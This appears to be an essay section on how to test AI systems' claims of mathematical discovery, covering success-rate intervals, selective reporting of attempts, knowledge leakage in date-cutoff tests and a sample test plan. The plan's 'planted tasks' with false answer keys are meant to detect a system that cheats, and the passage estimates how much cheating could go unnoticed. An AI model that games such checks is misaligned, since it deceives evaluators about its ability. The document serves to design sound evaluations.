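First Proof's questions all had known answers, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a system can discover anything. In September 2026, Epoch AI ran a prospective test, FrontierMath Erdős, on the 68 Erdős problems it had listed as open. Each problem had a fixed limit of $300 or 72 hours. The run solved 2 of the 68, or 2.9%.

Such a small count leaves a lot of uncertainty. The simplest formula for a 95% interval would put the success rate between −1.1% and 7.0%, and a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. If *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of problems and *z* = 1.96, its limits are

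[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 2/68 and *n* = 68, this gives about 0.8% to 10%. That range holds for a larger collection of problems only if the 68 resemble a random sample of it. It may not hold for open problems in other fields, or for Erdős problems that Epoch AI left out.

The share of problems solved depends on which attempts are counted. All attempts together, not only those under the fixed budget, had solved 5 of the 68 problems, or 7.4%. Seventeen, or 25%, now have solutions from any source. The fixed-budget rate is the best guide to what someone could expect from spending $300 on one problem. The 7.4% figure measures what persistence can achieve, and the 25% figure mostly measures how much attention the problems have received.

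If the two solutions are correct and new, they still support the discovery claim. The other 66 problems went unsolved, so a mathematician should not expect a solution to any particular problem on this list at this price.

### Counting the attempts behind a success

The number of attempts matters because rare successes become likely when a system tries often enough. If one attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

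1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The same formula applies across problems. A system with only a 0.1% chance of solving each of 4,000 problems has about a 98% chance of solving at least one. A success might be a real discovery, but readers who heard only about it would greatly overestimate the system.

OpenAI helpfully disclosed that it had posed roughly 4,000 problems before its October 2026 release. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) treats the 372 published groups of results as solutions to 372 of those problems, which gives a success rate of 9.3%. But it also reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for only 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%, so the rate depends heavily on what one counts as a success.

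| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every published group | 372 | 9.3% |
| Groups with a claimed full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| Groups with a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 3.9% |

None of these is a clean success rate, for several reasons:

- The two numbers count different things, because one group of related results may answer several of the problems posed.
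- The model may have solved other problems that OpenAI left out as not significant enough, which would make the true rate higher.
- Some published proofs may be wrong, which would make it lower.
- OpenAI has not said how many attempts each problem received, and its claim of one prompt to one agent covers only the successful run.
- Nobody outside the company has the list of 4,000, so nobody can check how hard the problems were or whether all of them were open.

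These errors bias the result in opposite directions, so the true rate could be above or below 9.3%. Leech and colleagues' comparison with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement has the same weakness. The rate could have fallen simply because the later problems were harder.

OpenAI could fix most of this by publishing a table that lists the number of attempts, the cost and the outcome for each of the 4,000 problems. It could also have ruled out later changes to the list of problems by giving an outside group an encrypted copy before the first run, as First Proof's organisers did with their answers.

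### Tests by date

Another way to keep answers from a system is to train it only on text from before anyone knew them. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This would test for the kind of discovery that Zahavy thinks language models cannot make. Graders could recognise a partial success because they would know the answer.

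The cutoff year for the training text affects what the test measures. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. A model trained on text up to 1911 could have read both papers, so it would start with one of the assumptions that Zahavy considers the hard part. A 1906 cutoff would test whether the model can reach that assumption itself, while a 1911 cutoff would mainly test whether it can work through the long derivation from the assumption to the finished equations.

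Researchers have already trained models on old text. Ranke-4B, from a group at the University of Zurich, has a version trained on text up to 1913. Talkie, by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, was trained on English text from before 1931. These models are small by current standards, and far less text survives from before those dates than modern developers use. If a model trained this way failed to discover general relativity, the cause might be its size or the shortage of text, so the failure would be poor evidence that language models in general can't do it.

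A success would be more impressive, but only if no later knowledge had leaked in. It can do so in several ways:

- A library may date a book by its first edition although the scan comes from a later one, with a modern introduction and footnotes.
- Developers may teach the model to answer questions by using examples from people or from a modern model, both of which know what happened next.
- The question can contain a hint. Someone who asks whether gravity might be a property of curved space has given away the main idea.
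- The person who reads the outputs may pick the one that resembles Einstein's theory from thousands that don't.

Dating the training texts carefully helps with the first of these, and testers can check for leaks by asking the model about later events. If a model with a 1911 cutoff can name the winners of the First World War, its training data included later text. Passing this check is weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because a single misdated physics textbook could reveal the answer without containing anything about the war. To deal with the last two, the testers should fix the question and the number of outputs beforehand, and have a physicist grade the outputs mixed with other theories.

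Testers can also test modern models by date, using results from after the model's knowledge cutoff. The system may need to search the literature, and that search must not return the answer. For 51 proofs from 24 published papers, *PACE* (2026) lets the system retrieve only versions of papers with a verified release date before the task's cutoff. This prevents a simple search for the published proof, but the model's training data may still include the proof or an earlier talk about it. Testers therefore also need to know the training date and be cautious about results that circulated before publication.

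### When the original authors judge the result

Proofs suit this kind of test because experts can usually agree on whether they work. Open-ended research is harder to grade because a study can be technically correct and still fail to answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents that used Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning projects and had the original authors judge the outcome.

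The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Checking only whether the code ran and the experiments finished would have missed the problems with the results, so the study is good evidence for using graders who understand the question.

Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and the authors were not ideal as the only judges. They know the question best, but they had already chosen one way to answer it and might undervalue another. A stronger test would pair each agent's paper with one by a human team that had the same question, time and computing budget. The authors and two outside specialists could then grade both papers without knowing which was which. If they also rejected most of the human papers, the agents' failure would be much weaker evidence that they lack research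 ability.

### A test plan for one claim

Suppose a company claims that, with one attempt and $100 per problem, its system can prove at least 30% of unpublished lemmas in number theory and combinatorics whose human proofs take at most 12 pages. The plan below would test that claim.

| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Questions | Collect 60 lemmas from specialists, check that the proofs are right, and draw 30 at random. Do not remove lemmas because an AI system can solve them. |
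| Secrecy | Give an outside group an encrypted copy of the questions and proofs. Use a service that keeps no data. |
| System | Record the exact model and harness. Allow web search, one attempt and $100 per lemma. Let the system reply that it has no proof. |
| Who runs it | The testers, on their own machines, with one fixed prompt and complete logs. |
| Planted tasks | Add 10 numerical problems, each with a false answer key within the system's reach. Score them separately. |
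| Comparison | Give each lemma to a specialist who has not seen it, with a search engine and eight hours. |
| Grading | Put all the proofs in the same format. Two specialists grade each one without knowing who or what wrote it, and a third settles disagreements. |
| Passing standard | Correct, with at most small repairs that nobody would need to review. |
| Verdict on the claim | 14 or more passes support it, 4 or fewer count against it, and anything between leaves it undecided. |
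| Publication | Release every answer, log and report on a date fixed in advance. |

The limits of 14 and 4 come from the Wilson interval. With 14 passes out of 30, the whole interval lies above 30%, and with 4 it lies below. The undecided range is wide because the test uses only 30 lemmas. With 60 lemmas, 25 passes (42%) would be enough to support the claim, compared with 14 of 30 (47%).

The planted tasks can't prove that a system is honest. A system that returns none of the 10 false answers might still cheat on up to about 26% of such tasks, because at that rate it would avoid all ten in about one test out of twenty. If it returns one, the testers should read the logs for the other 30 problems before accepting any of its proofs.

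Most of the money would pay for people's time. The system's budget for the lemmas is $3,000, while the human comparison takes up to 240 hours of specialists' work. First Proof needed thirty referees to grade 39 answers in two days, so grading up to 60 answers at the same pace would take up to about 46 referees. The testers could save money by leaving out the human comparison, but they would then learn only whether the system reached 30%, not whether that is better than a specialist could do in a day.
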